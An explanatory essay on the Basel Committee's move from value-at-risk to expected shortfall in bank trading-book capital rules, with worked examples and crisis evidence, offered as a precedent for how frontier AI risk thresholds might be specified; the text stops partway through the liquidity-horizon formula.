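# Banking regulation's move from value-at-risk to expected shortfall as a precedent for AI risk limits

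## What value-at-risk and expected shortfall measure

Value-at-risk and expected shortfall both estimate how much a bank could lose from trading. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that the bank will not exceed with a stated probability, such as 99%, over a stated period. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in a stated percentage of the worst cases, such as the worst 2.5%. Regulators first used VaR, and then ES, to decide how much of its own money a bank must have to cover trading losses.

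Those regulators coordinate through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central-bank governors set up in 1975 and which usually meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. In 1996 the Committee issued its first rule for trading losses, based on VaR. The rule did not prepare banks for losses they suffered in the 2007–09 crisis, as the Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) acknowledges. The Committee then moved to ES in a reform that it issued in 2016 and revised in 2019.

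The developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) and the governments that oversee them face a similar decision. They must say how much risk of an AI catastrophe is too much, which requires choosing what to measure. What they can learn from a banking regulator's change of measure depends largely on which losses each measure counts, as a small example shows.

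### Trading books, capital and internal models

A bank's trading book is the set of positions in bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives that it means to resell soon, or that it holds to profit from price movements or to hedge other trades. The Basel Committee's *Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) defines the trading book by the bank's intention, so loans that the bank means to keep fall outside it. The Bank of England's *Risk measurement and capital requirements for banks* adds that trading positions also differ in practice because banks value them at current market prices. A fall in prices therefore becomes a loss on the day it happens, even if the bank sells nothing.

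Capital is a bank's own funds, mainly money invested by shareholders and retained profits. Losses reduce capital before they affect depositors. A capital requirement is the minimum capital a bank must hold. In 1996 the Basel Committee wanted banks to have "an explicit capital cushion" against falling prices (*Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks*, 1996). Capital requirements also influence which positions a bank takes, since positions with higher requirements tie up more of the shareholders' money.

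The regulator can set the size of the cushion with a fixed formula, which the Basel rules call the standardised approach. Alternatively, the bank can calculate it with its own risk model, called an internal model, if its supervisor permits. The Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) describes how such models worked at the large banks of the time. The bank feeds in its current positions and a history of the "risk factors" that drive their value, such as interest rates, exchange rates and share prices. In historical simulation, the model applies each past movement in those factors to today's portfolio and records what the bank would have gained or lost, which gives a long list of simulated profits and losses. Other versions produce a similar distribution from estimated volatilities and correlations, or from randomly drawn price scenarios.

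### From a list of losses to one number

VaR and ES each reduce that list to a single number. Suppose the list has 1,000 equally likely entries, ranked from the worst loss to the largest gain. The 99% VaR is the eleventh-worst entry. The ten entries above it could all grow a hundredfold without changing the VaR. The 97.5% ES is the average of the 25 worst entries, so a change in any of them changes the result. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) describes VaR as the threshold where the tail starts and ES as an average of the outcomes in the tail.

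The percentage attached to each measure is its confidence level, the probability that fixes where the tail begins. At 97.5% the tail is the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Write $L$ for the loss over the chosen period (a gain counts as a negative loss) and $c$ for the confidence level. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_c(L)=\inf\{\ell : P(L\le \ell)\ge c\}$$

which is the smallest amount $\ell$ such that the probability of losing no more than $\ell$ is at least $c$. Expected shortfall averages VaR over every confidence level from $c$ upwards:

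$$\mathrm{ES}_c(L)=\frac{1}{1-c}\int_c^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

Both formulas follow Acerbi and Tasche's *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002), with the signs reversed so that losses are positive. They also proved that ES is the same quantity as "conditional value-at-risk", a name common in the optimisation literature.

A position that loses 1,000 with probability 0.9% and otherwise loses nothing has a 99% VaR of 0, because the probability of losing nothing is 99.1%. The ES is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, which consist of the 0.9% in which the bank loses 1,000 and another 1.6% in which it loses nothing. The ES is therefore $(0.009\times 1{,}000)/0.025=360$.

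If the possible loss grows to 10,000 with the same probability, the VaR stays at 0 and the ES rises to 3,600. The table shows two more variations.

| Position | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loses 1,000 with probability 0.9% | 0 | 360 |
| Loses 10,000 with probability 0.9% | 0 | 3,600 |
| Loses 1,000 with probability 1.1% | 1,000 | 440 |
| Two independent positions, each losing 1,000 with probability 0.9% | 1,000 | 720 |

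In the third row, VaR jumps from zero to the full 1,000 when the probability of the loss rises from 0.9% to 1.1%, while ES rises by 80. VaR makes the same jump if the probability stays at 0.9% and the regulator raises the confidence level from 99% to 99.5%. Acerbi and Tasche proved that ES has no such jumps as the confidence level changes, whatever the distribution of losses.

In the last row, a bank holds two of the original positions, which are independent of each other. Each has a VaR of 0 on its own, but together they have a VaR of 1,000 because the chance that at least one fails is about 1.8%. VaR can therefore make the whole look riskier than the sum of its parts. If a bank splits its limits among trading desks, every desk could have a VaR of zero while the bank's VaR is well above zero. The ES of the whole never exceeds the sum of the ES of its parts (here the two are equal), a property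 mathematicians call subadditivity.

The current Basel rulebook, which the BIS publishes, describes ES as the average of all potential losses that exceed the VaR. Taken literally, that gives 1,000 for the first position, since the 97.5% VaR is 0 and the only loss above 0 is 1,000. It would still give 1,000 if the probability of that loss were 0.1%. The formula above averages over the whole of the worst 2.5% of outcomes, including the zeros, so it gives 360 for the first position and 40 for the rarer loss. The two definitions agree when losses are smoothly distributed, but they can differ widely when there is a small chance of one enormous loss, and the formula is the one to use.

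The example pairs a 99% VaR with a 97.5% ES because those are the levels in the old and new Basel rules. *Hull and White on the pros and cons of expected shortfall* points out that the two numbers are almost exactly equal when gains and losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. They differ when large losses are more common than the bell curve implies. ES has its own weakness here, because its value depends on the sizes of the rarest losses, which are the hardest to estimate. In the example, changing the estimated loss from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the ES from 360 to 3,600.

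### A limit on catastrophe as a value-at-risk limit

A catastrophe tolerance for frontier AI is the greatest risk of catastrophe that a developer or regulator is willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers state this maximum as a probability together with a severity, for instance in lives or economic damage. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold and cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers have mostly set limits on what a system can do instead of setting risk thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year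 that AI kills more than a million people. With $L$ as the number of deaths in a year, the rule is $P(L>1{,}000{,}000)\le 0.0001$, which by the definition of VaR is equivalent to $\mathrm{VaR}_{99.99\%}(L)\le 1{,}000{,}000$. A threshold with one probability and one severity is therefore a VaR limit, and it has the same weakness, because the developer complies whether the tolerated event would kill two million people or two billion. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting several pairs, with a smaller permitted probability for each greater severity, and Koessler and colleagues allow for such thresholds, but the rule still wouldn't distinguish between outcomes above the highest severity.

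### The 1996 market risk rule

The Committee's first international agreement on capital, in 1988, dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers fail to repay. By the early 1990s large banks were trading much more, and in April 1993 the Committee proposed a standardised formula for the risk of price movements. It issued the final rule in January 1996, to take effect by the end of 1997. The rule let banks choose between a revised formula and their own models.

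A bank that chose its own model had to compute VaR every day at the 99% level, for price movements over ten trading days, from at least a year of price history. The Committee picked ten days because a bank may be unable to sell a losing position quickly when markets dry up. Banks could calculate a one-day VaR and multiply it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The requirement on day $t$ was then

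$$C_t=\max\left\{\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1},\; m\cdot\frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\mathrm{VaR}_{t-i}\right\},\qquad m\ge 3$$

that is, the greater of the previous day's VaR and the average VaR of the last sixty business days times a multiplier of at least 3. For a bank with a steady one-day VaR of 10 million dollars, the ten-day VaR is about 32 million and the requirement about 95 million. The supervisor could set the multiplier higher if it thought poorly of the bank's risk management, and up to 1 more was added automatically if the bank's losses had exceeded its VaR too often.

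The Basel Committee's amendment attached conditions to this permission. The supervisor had to approve the model explicitly, after satisfying itself that the system was sound, that the bank had enough staff who understood it, and that the model had a record of reasonable accuracy. The bank needed a risk control unit that was independent of the traders and reported directly to senior management. It also had to use the model in its daily business, so that it could not manage its risks with a different model from the one it showed the supervisor. Finally, it had to run stress tests, which estimate what the portfolio would lose in a specified disaster such as the 1987 share crash.

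### Why supervisors accepted banks' own models

The Basel Committee started with a formula in 1993 rather than letting banks calculate their own safety requirements, which is an odd thing for a regulator to allow. Banks objected to the formula on three grounds, which the Committee set out in 1995. They said it gave them no credit for better risk measurement and too little for diversification, the tendency of losses on some positions to offset gains on others. They also said it did not fit the systems they already ran, so they would have to measure the same risk twice. American Banker's *Debate*, a report from the time, records that US bank regulators objected alongside the US banks.

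A crude formula that requires the same capital for a hedged and an unhedged portfolio gives a bank no reason to hedge, and the Committee did not want its rule to hold back improvements in risk management. But it also wanted to know whether banks' models could be trusted, so in the second half of 1994 it gave fifteen large banks the same test portfolio of about 350 positions and asked each to calculate the portfolio's ten-day, 99% VaR.

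The answers were far apart, partly because of misunderstandings about the portfolio and different treatments of options. After the Committee allowed for these, slightly over half of the answers were reasonably close, but significant differences remained among the rest. Some banks had used a few months of price history and others several years. Some had added up their interest rate, currency and equity risks, while others had assumed that these risks partly offset each other. The Committee called the results "sufficiently reassuring", which seems generous. It kept the test's 99% level and ten-day period in the rule, and limited one cause of the spread by requiring at least a year of price history. It first proposed that banks add up their risks across the broad categories, but after they commented, it let them use their own estimated correlations if the supervisor was satisfied with the method.

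Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, give the fullest version of the supervisors' case. Both were vice presidents of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which would apply the policy they were explaining. They expected capital requirements to track each bank's actual risks as those risks changed, and common parameters to make banks easier to compare. Their most interesting argument is that a bank that uses the model to run its own business wants it to be accurate, so the bank's interests may be closer to the supervisor's than if it produced the number only for the regulator.

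Banks also had a financial reason to prefer internal models. In December 1996 the Basel Committee (1996) reported, from estimates on the actual portfolios of major banks, that these models would generally produce a lower capital requirement than the standardised formula. The Committee regarded the lower requirement as a fair reward for diversification and an incentive to build good models. Inevitably, it also gave banks an incentive to use models that produced low risk estimates, which is why the multiplier and the conditions on approval mattered.

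Banks disliked the multiplier most, and some told the Basel Committee that their models were precise enough not to need one. The Committee replied by listing the models' weaknesses: extreme price movements are more frequent than the bell curve implies, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, positions change during the day, the models miss exceptional events, and many models value complex instruments by simplified methods. Hendricks and Hirtle add that even a perfect ten-day, 99% VaR would make a poor capital standard. Losses would exceed it in one ten-day period out of a hundred, or about once in four years, and several banks with similar positions might exhaust their capital at the same time.

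Hendricks and Hirtle considered replacing the multiplier with a much higher confidence level, a 99.999% VaR, but rejected the idea. Events that rare leave too few observations to check whether a model estimates their probability correctly, so the requirement would have had only "a false sense of precision". A flat multiplier was cruder but easier to apply, and the results of banks' stress tests helped to persuade supervisors that a multiplier of 3 was about enough.

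Multiplying VaR by three is a reasonable correction for an ordinary portfolio, whose VaR rises and falls roughly in line with its larger losses. But the position that loses 1,000 with probability 0.9% has a VaR of zero, and tripling it still gives zero, even if the loss is 10,000. A stress test might well have exposed such a position, and a supervisor could then have pressed the bank to reduce it, but the formula for the charge did not include stress test results.

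## Why the Basel Committee dropped value-at-risk

The 1996 rule's first severe test came in August 2007, when trading in mortgage-linked securities began to dry up. Over the next two years, some banks' trading losses far exceeded the capital the rule had required them to hold. *ICB submission* (2011), a paper for the UK's Independent Commission on Banking, cites a Bank of England finding that, at worst, trading book losses reached six times the trading book capital banks had before the crisis. If a bank with losses that large had its capital set entirely by the 1996 formula, which multiplied average ten-day VaR by at least three, it lost at least eighteen times its VaR, though over many months rather than ten days.

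The Basel Committee responded with a quick repair in July 2009, and in May 2012 it began proposing to replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall. Some of what had gone wrong resulted from value-at-risk itself, but much of it would have happened with any measure.

### Losses and exceptions in 2007–09

The Financial Services Authority, which then supervised UK banks, counted 240 billion dollars of firms' crisis losses in *The prudential regime for trading activities* (2010). Of this, 144 billion came from the trading book and 96 billion from the banking book, which holds loans and other positions that banks don't mean to trade. Positions carried at "fair value", which is roughly the current market price, accounted for 225 billion of the losses. At least 81 billion dollars of losses therefore came from positions that firms carried at fair value but kept in the banking book. The VaR charge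 generally did not apply there, so a better measure for the trading book would not have added any capital for those positions.

The usual check on a trading-book VaR model is to count exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeds the VaR. Jorion notes in *Risk Management Lessons* that a sound 99% model should produce two or three a year. He also gives the best-known loss of the period, the 19 billion dollars that the Swiss bank UBS lost on mortgage-backed securities in 2007. In *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, the trade magazine Risk collected the exceptions that five banks reported for the third quarter of 2007. The last column of the table shows how many exceptions a correct model would produce on average in a quarter of about 63 trading days.

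| Bank | Confidence level | Exceptions, third quarter of 2007 | Expected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 |

The American banks reported against a 95% VaR, which losses should exceed more often, so their exception counts look worse than they are. Goldman's five exceptions could easily be chance. Lehman had three, the number expected from a correct model, and went bankrupt a year later. *Exceptions to the rule*, another article in Risk, concluded that exceptions could not be used to predict which banks would fail.

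The models were also wrong in the quiet years before the crisis. By the middle of 2007, UBS had reported no exceptions since 1998, although a correct 99% VaR would have produced about twenty. Lehman had none in the first half of 2007, when it should have had about six. Both models had overstated ordinary daily risk for years, and UBS's model badly understated the risk of a bad day once the crisis began.

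Exceptions rose again in April 2008 and peaked in November and December, after Lehman's collapse, according to data the Financial Services Authority collected from UK firms. After each peak, exceptions took more than a month to return to normal. One reason is that a model based on past prices adjusts slowly. If a bank estimates volatility from the last 250 trading days, weighted equally, and volatility suddenly quadruples, the estimate will have risen by only about 50% after 20 trading days.

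The regulator found other causes. Some models left out market variables that drove the losses, such as expected dividends and the correlations implied by option prices. They also did not account for how many other firms held the same positions, so they assumed a liquid market that disappeared when everyone tried to sell. Some firms revalued certain positions only occasionally, so prices looked steadier in the models' data than they were.

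Nearly all of this is evidence against the models that produced the VaR numbers, but much less of it is evidence against VaR itself. By definition, losses exceed a correct 99% VaR on 1% of days, even in a crisis, so UBS's sixteen exceptions show that its model set the threshold too low. They don't bear on the complaint that VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold, and an ES calculated from the same simulated profits and losses would also have been too low. The Financial Services Authority did blame VaR as well as the models. It considered VaR a good guide in normal times, but thought a capital standard built on it could not cover the rare, severe events that regulators should worry about most.

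### The stopgap of July 2009

The Committee could not wait for a full review, so it kept the existing VaR charge and added a second one, called stressed VaR, in a package known as Basel 2.5. To calculate stressed VaR, a bank runs its current portfolio through the price movements of a past period of market stress instead of those of the recent past. The bank in the earlier example had a ten-day VaR of about 32 million dollars and a requirement of about 95 million. If its stressed VaR was twice as high, and its supervisor applied the minimum multiplier of 3 to both, its requirement tripled to about 285 million.

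A further charge, the incremental risk charge, covered losses on bonds and similar instruments when the issuer defaulted or when a rating agency downgraded the issuer and the price fell. Banks calculated it with their own models over a year instead of ten days. The Committee no longer trusted internal models for most securitisations, which are securities backed by pools of loans such as mortgages, so it set fixed charges for them in line with those in the banking book. Banks could keep modelling only one group of securitisations, the "correlation trading" portfolios.

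These additions raised capital requirements substantially but left the basic design unchanged, as the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of trading book capital requirements* (2012) acknowledges. Stressed VaR was still a 99% VaR, so a loss with a 0.9% probability under stressed conditions added nothing to it. Banks' intention to trade still determined which positions belonged in the trading book, so a bank could look for the book with the lower charge. The Basel Committee later found that the incremental risk charge gave widely different results from one bank to another.

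The Committee had also left the standardised approach unchanged since 1996, which made it harder for supervisors to discipline a bank with a bad model. In principle, they could withdraw permission to use the model and move the bank to the standardised formula. But the formula took so little account of what the bank held that the move could increase its capital requirement enormously, and supervisors found it difficult to impose at short notice.

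Stressed VaR has its own problem, which the Financial Services Authority raised in August 2010. Data from the chosen period of stress become less relevant as products and markets change. For example, a bank can't look up how a security invented in 2015 behaved in 2008. *ICB submission* argued more broadly that adjusting rules after each crisis would always leave regulators a step behind the next one.

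### Losses beyond the threshold

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (May 2012) proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall (ES) because ES better captures tail risk. The second consultation, published under the same title in 2013, and the explanatory note of 2019 give a fuller list of reasons.

The first reason is that VaR and stressed VaR left out losses with less than a 1% chance of occurring. According to the note, this encouraged banks to hold positions with little risk in normal conditions and very large losses in rare ones. The position in the first section that loses 1,000 with probability 0.9% is an example. A bank that sells insurance against an unlikely event collects a premium every year and, under a VaR rule, may need no capital for the payout. ES weakens the incentive to hold such positions because it counts the payout. The note does not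 measure how far banks acted on this incentive, a question for the later section on exploitation.

Mathematicians had made a related objection before the crisis. In *Coherent measures of risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues set out four properties that a sensible measure of required capital should have. If one portfolio loses at least as much as another in every outcome, it should need at least as much capital. Adding cash to a portfolio should reduce the requirement by the same amount. Doubling every position should double the requirement. VaR has these three properties but lacks the fourth, subadditivity, as the two independent positions in the first section showed. Without subadditivity, a firm could reduce its requirement by dividing the same positions among separate companies.

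The failure can also make VaR favour the more dangerous of two portfolios. Suppose a bank has 100 million dollars to put into bonds, and each issuer has a 0.8% chance of defaulting, in which case its bond becomes worthless. The bank can buy the bonds of a single issuer, or put a million into each of 100 issuers whose defaults are independent. Ignoring interest, the results are:

| Portfolio | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
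|---|---:|---:|
| 100 million in one issuer | 0 | 32 million |
| 1 million in each of 100 issuers | 3 million | 3.4 million |

With one issuer, the chance of losing nothing is 99.2%, so the VaR is zero. With 100 issuers, the chance of at most two defaults is only about 95%, and the chance of at most three is just over 99%, so the VaR is 3 million. A bank that wanted to minimise its VaR would put everything into one issuer and accept a 0.8% chance of losing it all. ES is much higher for the single-issuer portfolio than for the diversified one.

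How often this happens in a real trading book is less clear. VaR is subadditive at the confidence levels regulators use if gains and losses follow a normal distribution, and the failure may rarely matter for large, varied portfolios of shares and currencies. It matters most for positions with a small chance of a large loss, such as bonds, credit derivatives and options the bank has sold. Credit products were a key source of losses in the crisis, so the mathematicians' objection mattered in practice.

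### Faults that any measure would have shared

The Committee's other reasons concern the data and assumptions that banks used to calculate VaR. The 1996 rule let banks estimate risk from relatively recent prices, and by early 2007 those prices came from a long calm period. Suppose a portfolio's daily gains and losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1 million in the data, and the true standard deviation then rises to $4 million. The 99% VaR from the old data is $2.33 million and the 97.5% ES is $2.34 million. Using ES instead of VaR would raise the estimate by about half a percent, but an accurate estimate would be four times as high.

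Using recent data also made the capital requirement rise just after banks had lost capital, so they had to find more or sell assets. Campbell found in *The risk of value-at-risk*, a survey for Risk, that banks' reported VaR increased sharply in 2008, most steeply towards the end of the year. The remedy for both problems is to calculate the measure from a period of stress. The Committee had already done this for VaR in 2009 and proposed to do the same for ES.

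The assumption that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days was wrong in the same way. When markets dried up, banks had to keep positions for much longer than planned, and the prices of those positions fell because buyers demanded a discount for anything hard to resell. ISDA, the trade association for derivatives dealers, and three other associations argued in their joint response to the first consultation that the fall in price for many credit products exceeded even a pessimistic estimate of all future default losses (ISDA 2012). If it takes forty days to sell a position instead of ten, the usual square-root rule doubles both VaR and ES, so switching to ES would not correct the ten-day assumption. The Committee had to change the period itself, and it proposed longer periods for less liquid markets.

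Measured credit risk also depended on the period. A bond whose issuer has a 5% chance of defaulting within a year has only about a 0.2% chance of defaulting within ten trading days. If the bond is worth 100 and becomes worthless on default, its ten-day 99% VaR for default is zero. Its ten-day 97.5% ES is better, at about 8, but over a year both measures are 100. Lengthening the period therefore raises the measured risk far more than switching from VaR to ES. The Committee eventually removed default risk from the ES calculation and gave it a separate capital charge.

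Banks could also reduce their capital requirement by assuming that, say, shares and currencies would not fall together, which they estimated from pre-crisis data. In the crisis this diversification benefit disappeared. Suppose a bank has two desks, each with an ES of 10 million and normally distributed results. If the results are uncorrelated, the bank's ES is about 14 million. If they become perfectly correlated, it is 20 million, and a bank with capital of 14 million has nearly a third less than it needs. Subadditivity doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees only that the bank's ES will not exceed 20 million, and a regulator still has to decide how much less capital is safe. The Committee therefore proposed to limit the credit that banks get for diversification, whichever measure they use. The models also understated the risk that a hedge and the position it protects would stop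 moving together.

A risk measure also depends on the prices that go into it, because a bank can hardly estimate what its positions might lose if it doesn't know what they are worth today. The Financial Services Authority compared six UK banks' valuations as of June 2009 and found that they made very different allowances for the chance that specialist bond insurers would fail to pay. In the most extreme case, using the benchmark method would have changed the value of one bank's positions by 4.7 billion dollars.

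In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), a comment on the Committee's next general capital rules, Daníelsson, Embrechts, Goodhart and colleagues had criticised the Committee for relying on VaR when better measures existed. Their main warning was about a deeper problem, that risk models treat market prices as unaffected by banks' own decisions. If many banks use similar models, a fall in prices raises their VaR at the same time, they sell to reduce it, and the selling pushes prices down further. A rule meant to make each bank safer could therefore make a crash worse.

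The 2019 note nearly makes this argument when it explains that markets dry up quickly if the whole banking system has similar positions. By 2013 the Committee also complained that capital requirements depended too much on internal models, which reflect "a private view of risk". In 1997 Hendricks and Hirtle had hoped that banks' own use of their models would bring their interests closer to the supervisor's. But even a bank that wants an accurate estimate of its own losses has little reason to consider how its selling affects others. ES doesn't change that, and could start the same spiral of selling if every bank calculated it from recent prices. The stressed calibration helps more, because an estimate that already assumes a crisis rises less when one arrives.

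### Objections to expected shortfall

ISDA and the other industry associations supported replacing VaR with ES, partly because ES is subadditive and partly because they expected an average of many losses to be more stable than a single point. But they wanted a 95% confidence level instead of the 97.5% the Committee chose, so that the average would include more observations, about twelve in a 250-day history instead of about six. They also wanted to reduce the minimum multiplier from 3 to 1. Both requests had statistical arguments behind them, and both would have lowered the banks' requirements compared with the alternatives.

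The associations objected mainly to the stressed calibration, which they called double counting because other rules already required banks to have extra capital for bad times and US supervisors ran their own stress tests. They proposed basing the minimum requirement on expected shortfall in normal conditions and letting supervisors add a buffer for stress. They also thought that a single period of stress made little sense for a diversified portfolio, whose main risk is that its hedges fail, and that banks could easily arbitrage an estimate based on a few stressful days.

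In reply, the Committee argued in 2013 that a bank needs its capital most in periods of stress, so the minimum should be enough for those periods. It did remove one duplication, since a single stressed ES would replace the two VaR charges of Basel 2.5. The crisis losses support the Committee's argument about stress, although the associations had a point about diversified portfolios. The Committee itself accepted that different markets aren't all stressed at the same time, and that choosing the stress period would need care.

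Hull and White were more doubtful about ES itself. They thought it might be the better measure for regulators, but warned that it is almost impossible to check against later losses, an objection similar to one Embrechts made, and that it might be less stable than VaR. The warning about stability contradicts the associations' expectation, and which of them is right depends on the losses. An average of moderate losses is steadier than any one of them, but if one loss in the tail is far larger than the rest, the average depends mostly on whether that loss is in the data. VoxEU's *Why risk is hard to measure* found VaR superior in practice, though easier to manipulate, and recommended publishing a margin of error with every estimate because most risk models are very inaccurate.

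David Rowe, a risk consultant who wrote for Risk, rejected the reform altogether. In his view, using ES implies knowledge of the tail that nobody has. In his summary of a January 2014 column, listed beside *Its Seismology Not Roulette* (2015), he said the Committee should abandon its central proposal as a costly distraction. He also criticized VaR's supporters, who he said had "greatly oversold" a valuable tool. As the 2015 title suggests, estimating tail losses is more like seismology than roulette. A casino knows the exact odds of every number on the wheel, but a seismologist may know where a large earthquake is possible without being able to give its probability with any confidence.

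For example, suppose a position loses 1,000 on any given day with probability 0.2%, and otherwise loses nothing. Its true 97.5% ES is 80. A bank that estimates the ES from the last 250 days has about a 61% chance of finding no loss in its data, which gives an estimate of zero. If it finds one loss, the estimate is 160, and if it finds two, 320, so the estimate is never correct. The true 99% VaR is zero, and the bank will estimate it correctly about 99% of the time. VaR does well in such a comparison because estimating it requires less information about losses, but in this case even a correct VaR is useless because it leaves out the possible loss of 1,000.

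Rowe was therefore right that ES can give a false impression of precision, but that is a weak reason to keep VaR. A regulator still has to set a requirement, and the old rule also relied on an assumption about the tail, that three times VaR was about enough, whatever the bank held. The size of some rare losses is also easier to know than their probability. A bank that has sold insurance with a payout of 10,000 knows from the contract that it could lose that much, even if it can only guess how likely that is. With ES, the requirement can reflect that amount, but only if someone puts the event into the model. If the model uses only past prices, both ES and VaR will miss an event that has never happened.

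## How the expected shortfall charge is calculated and calibrated

When the Basel Committee replaced VaR with ES, it also had to decide where the tail should begin, which past prices banks should use, how long to assume they would need to sell their positions, and how much credit to give them for diversification. These decisions affect a bank's capital requirement far more than the change of measure does.

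### Why the Committee chose 97.5%

In 2013 the Basel Committee argued that a 97.5% ES would give "a broadly similar level of risk capture" to the old 99% VaR. It also expected the results to be generally more stable and often less sensitive to extreme observations. It wanted the requirement to respond to the size of tail losses without changing much for an ordinary portfolio.

The table shows how close the two measures are. The Student t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but produces more large losses, and the fewer degrees of freedom it has, the more common those losses are. Units differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

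| Distribution of losses | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | Difference | 99% ES |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 2.33 | 2.34 | 0.5% | 2.67 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 3.75 | 3.99 | 7% | 5.22 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.54 | 5.04 | 11% | 7.00 |

*An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals* (2013), a set of calculations accompanying a VoxEU article, found much the same result. It put the difference at 10% or less for distributions with many large losses, and concluded that the switch had a minimal effect on the size of the estimate.

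The last column shows that switching to ES and keeping the 99% level would have raised the estimate by 15% in the first row, 39% in the second and 54% in the third. The Committee gave up most of that increase by lowering the confidence level. The lower level lets a bank with 250 days of data average about six losses instead of two or three.

The two measures agree only when losses are smoothly distributed. For the position in the first section that loses 1,000 with probability 0.9%, the switch raises the estimate from 0 to 360. But if the probability is 1.1%, the estimate falls from 1,000 to 440. The reform can therefore cut the measured risk of a position with a rare, large loss by more than half.

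### Finding the period of stress

The Basel Committee wants the ES to reflect what today's portfolio would lose in a crisis. A bank can't directly apply the price movements of 2008, because many of the risk factors in its model don't have prices going back that far. *Internal models approach*, the chapter of the Basel rulebook that sets out the calculation, therefore has the bank estimate the stressed ES indirectly.

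The bank first picks a reduced set of risk factors that matter for its portfolio and have a long price history, and its supervisor must approve the choice. It then searches the years since at least 2007 for the twelve months that would have been worst for its current portfolio, and calculates the ES from that period with the reduced set. Finally, it scales the result up to allow for the factors it left out:

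$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathrm{ES}_{R,S}\times\max\left\{\frac{\mathrm{ES}_{F,C}}{\mathrm{ES}_{R,C}},\,1\right\}$$

Here $R$ is the reduced set of factors, $F$ the full set, $S$ the stress period and $C$ the current period, which is the latest twelve months. Suppose the reduced set gives an ES of 30 million dollars in the stress period and 10 million in the current period, while the full set gives 12 million in the current period. The ratio is 12/10 = 1.2, so the stressed ES is 30 × 1.2 = 36 million dollars. The ratio's minimum of 1 matters when the omitted factors reduce current risk, for instance because they drive the value of a hedge. Without the minimum, the bank could lower its stressed ES by assuming that the hedge would also have worked in the stress period.

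The reduced set must produce at least 75% of the full ES, on average over the previous twelve weeks, so the ratio of full to reduced ES can't stay above about 1.33. The Committee describes this as explaining 75% of the variation of the full model, but the test only compares the sizes of the two estimates. A reduced set could pass even if its losses fell on different days from the full set's.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the omitted factors matter as much in a crisis as they do now. In the example, they add 20% to today's ES, so the formula adds 20% to the 2008 ES. If they belong to a market that has never been through a crisis, the right figure might be 20% or 100%, and the bank has no data to determine which. The Financial Services Authority raised this problem about stressed VaR in 2010, and the formula makes it manageable but does not solve it. A similar difficulty arose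 when new benchmark interest rates replaced older ones. The Committee let banks use the old benchmark for the stress period and the new one for the current period, which is sensible but relies on the two behaving alike.

In practice, most banks choose a stress period from the same crisis. The Basel Committee's *Analysis of the trading book hypothetical portfolio exercise* (2014) describes a trial in which 41 banks from 13 countries applied the draft rules to identical test portfolios. All but six of the stress periods they chose included the last quarter of 2008. Capital requirements for trading therefore depend heavily on a few months of one crisis, and a future crisis may hit different markets.

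The stressed calibration also changes what the 97.5% confidence level means. ES averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes in one exceptionally bad year. If such a year comes once every twenty years, and losses that large never happen in other years, they make up about 0.125% of all outcomes. So in normal times, the probability that the bank's losses stay below the estimate is much higher than 97.5%.

### Liquidity horizons

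The 1996 rule assumed a ten-day horizon for every position. The Basel Committee now assigns each risk factor one of five liquidity horizons. A liquidity horizon is the time a bank would need to sell or hedge its exposure in a stressed market without moving prices. Several rows below refer to credit spreads, the extra yield that investors demand for lending to a borrower who might default.

| Liquidity horizon | Examples of risk factors |
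|---|---|
| 10 days | Share prices of large companies; interest rates in major currencies |
| 20 days | Share prices of small companies; spreads of highly rated governments |
| 40 days | Spreads of highly rated companies |
| 60 days | Spreads of low-rated companies; interest rate volatility |
| 120 days | Volatility of credit spreads |

The Committee assigns these horizons because each bank might expect to sell quickly and overlook that others will be selling at the same time. A bank can use a longer horizon if its supervisor agrees, but it can use a shorter one only when the instrument matures before the assigned horizon ends.

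The Basel Committee's first method for using the horizons did not work well. In 2013 it wanted banks to measure price changes directly over each horizon, which then went up to 250 days. The Committee recognised that a sample of 100 separate one-month changes needs more than eight years of data, so it allowed the periods to overlap. For a 120-day horizon, the first change could run from day 0 to day 120 and the second from day 1 to day 121.

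Hull and White objected that these changes are far from independent. With 250 overlapping periods of 120 days, one large daily movement in a credit spread can appear in 120 of the 250 scenarios. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. *An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals*, however, found that overlapping periods seemed to bias the estimates and sometimes made them so uncertain that they were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the 2014 trial, the 250-day horizon for certain credit spreads gave some banks a profit in every historical scenario, and therefore an expected shortfall that was a gain.

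The final rule drops the longest horizon and uses only ten-day changes, which the bank scales up. The Basel Committee gave the formula in its 2016 standard:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\sqrt{\mathrm{ES}_{T}(P)^2+\sum_{j=2}^{5}\left(\mathrm{ES}_{T}(P,j)\sqrt{\frac{LH_j-LH_{j-1}}{T}}\right)^2}$$

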